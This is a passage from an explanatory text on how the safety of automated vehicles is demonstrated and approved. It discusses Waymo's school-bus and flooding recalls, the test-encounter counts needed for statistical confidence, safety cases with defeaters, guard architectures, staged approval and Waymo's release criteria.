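| EU AI Act | Process | None; "appropriate" accuracy | In force since 2024, but only indirectly for vehicles |
| US federal rules | Self-certification | None for automated driving | Recalls after release |

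### Self-certification and two Waymo recalls

American vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, so it is easier to write one for braking distance than for a safety argument. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule covered automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can still investigate vehicles in use, and manufacturers must recall those with a safety defect. Recalls of automated vehicles often involve only a software update.

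In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars that had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, moved off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had announced updates to fix the problem.

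Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after all of them had received the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, then began looking into similar incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

Showing that a repair like this has worked takes many encounters. Suppose the old software went wrong at 1 in 100 stopped school buses. The new software would have to handle about 300 stopped buses without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it was below 1 in 10,000. A low overall crash rate is weak evidence that the software meets either limit, because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of a taxi's driving.

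The second recall followed an incident in which a driverless Waymo car did not come to a complete stop at a flooded, higher-speed road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that an estimated 100% of them had the defect. By contrast, a faulty mechanical part might be in only one car in fifty.

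Waymo first responded by limiting where its cars could drive. From 20 April 2026, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from roads with a raised risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). The shuttle's operator could similarly end its service at sunset. In the earlier example with 10% of encounters at night, this would reduce the failure rate from 0.95 to 0.5 per 10,000 encounters without changing the detector.

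### A safety case for the shuttle

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect them. The main claim for the shuttle is that it fails to brake in fewer than 1 of 10,000 encounters on this campus. Nobody can check that directly, so the team divides it into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a braking failure covers the danger | Stopping-distance calculations and injury data | Failures may injure people more often than 1 time in 100 |
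| The test encounters match real use | Counts of people at crossings, by day and night | More evening classes, or situations nobody has recorded |
| The oracle notices at least 95% of failures | Correct verdicts on all 72 staged failures | Real failures may be harder to notice |
| The tested shuttle meets the target | About 38,800 encounters without a confirmed failure | Luck, or too many similar encounters |
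| The shuttle in service is the one tested | Software version records and camera inspections | Later updates, or dirty cameras |
| The claim remains true in service | Operating records and monitor alarms | Failures that leave no record |

Other kinds of evidence support narrower claims. Searches and simulations can show that the team looked for dangerous situations and fixed what it found, but simulated encounters count toward the 38,800 only if the team has shown that the failure rate in the simulator matches the rate on the road. A proof can support a claim about the braking software, but not one about the people the detector misses. The monitor was running during the 38,800 encounters, so the result already includes its benefit, and multiplying the failure rate by the monitor's miss rate would count that benefit twice.

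Bloomfield and colleagues recommend searching for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle driving at someone. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, a reviewer might notice that the staged failures all used the same dummy in a bright jacket. The oracle's perfect score would then be weak evidence that it catches failures involving people in dark coats, and the team would have to stage more failures or weaken the claim.

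The remaining doubts are hard to add up. The oracle and the encounter test each carry a 2.5% risk of accepting a false claim, which together use up the 5% allowed. If a reviewer also sees a 5% chance that the mix of encounters has changed enough to matter, the total doubt could reach about 10%. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to combine such doubts is a research topic, and they expect that reviewers will often have to judge whether a doubt is still significant. Reviewers also have to look for bad assumptions among those the safety case sets out, so it is important that they do not work for the team.

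### How much to trust the learned component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby advise placing as little trust as possible in learned components. Traditional assurance of the most critical systems combines testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They think such an understanding is infeasible for a neural network, and that testing alone is not enough when very high confidence is needed. They would therefore surround the network with simpler "guards", some of which may be conventional software that engineers can examine thoroughly. With this defence in depth, if one layer fails, another should prevent the harm.

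For the shuttle, the guard could be a laser scanner with a geometric rule, like the monitor described earlier. Because engineers can understand the rule, they can infer more about untested cases from a few tests than they could with the camera network.

But adding a guard does not by itself reduce the number of encounters the team needs. If the team does not trust the detector at all, it has to show that the guard alone misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 encounters. If the team assumes that the detector misses 1 person in 100, the guard may miss 1 in 100 of those people. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 detector misses, all caught by the guard, and collecting that many misses also takes about 30,000 encounters. To need fewer encounters, the team has to stage detector failures or rely on its understanding of the guard's design.

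Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that a guard for a car often needs machine learning, because it has to know what else is on the road. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and software, narrowing the operating conditions, and adding further guards around any guards that use machine learning. They also accept that there is a spectrum between their approach and seeking assurance for the network itself. Their case is strongest when the required failure rate is very low, because road testing alone could not show that a system meets it. A target of 1 failure in a million encounters would require about 3 million failure-free encounters, or 171 years of service for one shuttle.

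### Approval in stages

Others would accept statistical evidence from a service that starts small and grows as its record improves. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's confidence bootstrapping is one way to decide how fast to expand. The risk in the early stages then depends on how much harm a single failure does.

The shuttle is a good candidate. If the operator stops the service at the first braking failure, and 1 failure in 100 injures someone, the trial causes at most 0.01 injuries on average, however unreliable the shuttle is. If the operator notices only 30% of failures, the service will have about 3.3 failures on average before it stops, causing about 0.033 injuries. The same plan would be much harder to defend for a motorway truck if half of its failures killed someone, because the first failure alone would cause at least 0.5 deaths on average.

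A staged trial also needs a justification for its first stage, when the service has no operating record. The team could start with an attendant who can brake, and count each encounter in which the shuttle would have failed without them. If the software changes between stages, each stage partly tests a different system. Practitioners at the car company that Song and colleagues studied rated the problem of reusing safety evidence across updates 3.8 out of 5 for importance and urgency.

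### When a better average is not enough

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who led the original drafting of UL 4600, argues that beating human drivers on average does not make an automated vehicle acceptable. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work, he says that a good average can hide negligent driving in particular situations. For a human driver, years of careful driving do not excuse running a red light. A good average can also hide a shift of risk onto people such as pedestrians.

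The school-bus recall fits this argument. NHTSA did not need to show that Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers, because the cars were breaking a rule that protects children, and individual incidents can reveal such a defect. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, which addresses part of the concern about shifted risk. Its figures do not show whether the reduction is equally large for children or people in wheelchairs.

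It is harder to show by testing that no group faces an unacceptable risk. As with rainy nights, a test in natural proportions includes few encounters with a small group. If 1% of the shuttle's encounters involve wheelchair users, showing that it meets the target for them would take 3 million encounters in natural proportions, or 30,000 staged encounters with wheelchair users or realistic dummies. If there are many such groups, even staged testing becomes impractical, and the team has to argue that the detector treats some of them alike.

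If regulators kept every vehicle with a known weakness off the road, they might exclude one that would prevent many injuries. Koopman's argument supports acting on specific defects and checking who bears the risk, but it does not require regulators to ignore the average. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends both "global" criteria, which use statistics for the system as a whole, and criteria for individual scenarios.

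### Waymo's acceptance criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, also call the choice between overall statistics and individual events a false one. They describe twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version of its system. Some concern the process, such as whether engineers have completed the hazard analysis and resolved known risks. Others concern driving:

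- Predicted crash rates, by severity, compared with an adjusted human benchmark.
- Performance when another road user causes a conflict, compared with a reference such as Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road.
- Compliance with traffic rules, including success rates per encounter for important ones.
- Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
- Performance in situations that could cause severe injuries.

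Each method has an owner who writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit the mileage, divide it among cities and release the software to part of the fleet first. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which guards against lowering the standard after seeing the results. It does not combine the twelve results into one risk figure, because Favarò and colleagues think a full calculation is currently impossible.

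The paper leaves out the targets. Of the five parts of a testable claim, it describes the events, the conditions and some units of exposure, but gives no upper bounds or confidence levels. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a version passed easily or barely, or whether the test was long enough to support the result. If Waymo applied these criteria to the software that drove past stopped school buses, either the target for that rule was too lenient or the prediction was wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published criteria. The people who check the safety case did not write it, but they also work for Waymo.

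Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators have to agree on which measures to use before they can agree on minimum values. No such agreement exists yet. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) found no consensus on how companies should demonstrate readiness, and *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or to argue that a learned driving system is safe. The UN regulation does not set minimum values, but it requires an approval authority to review the manufacturer's safety case. The authority could therefore insist on seeing the targets, the results and the amount of testing behind them, even if the manufacturer never publishes them.
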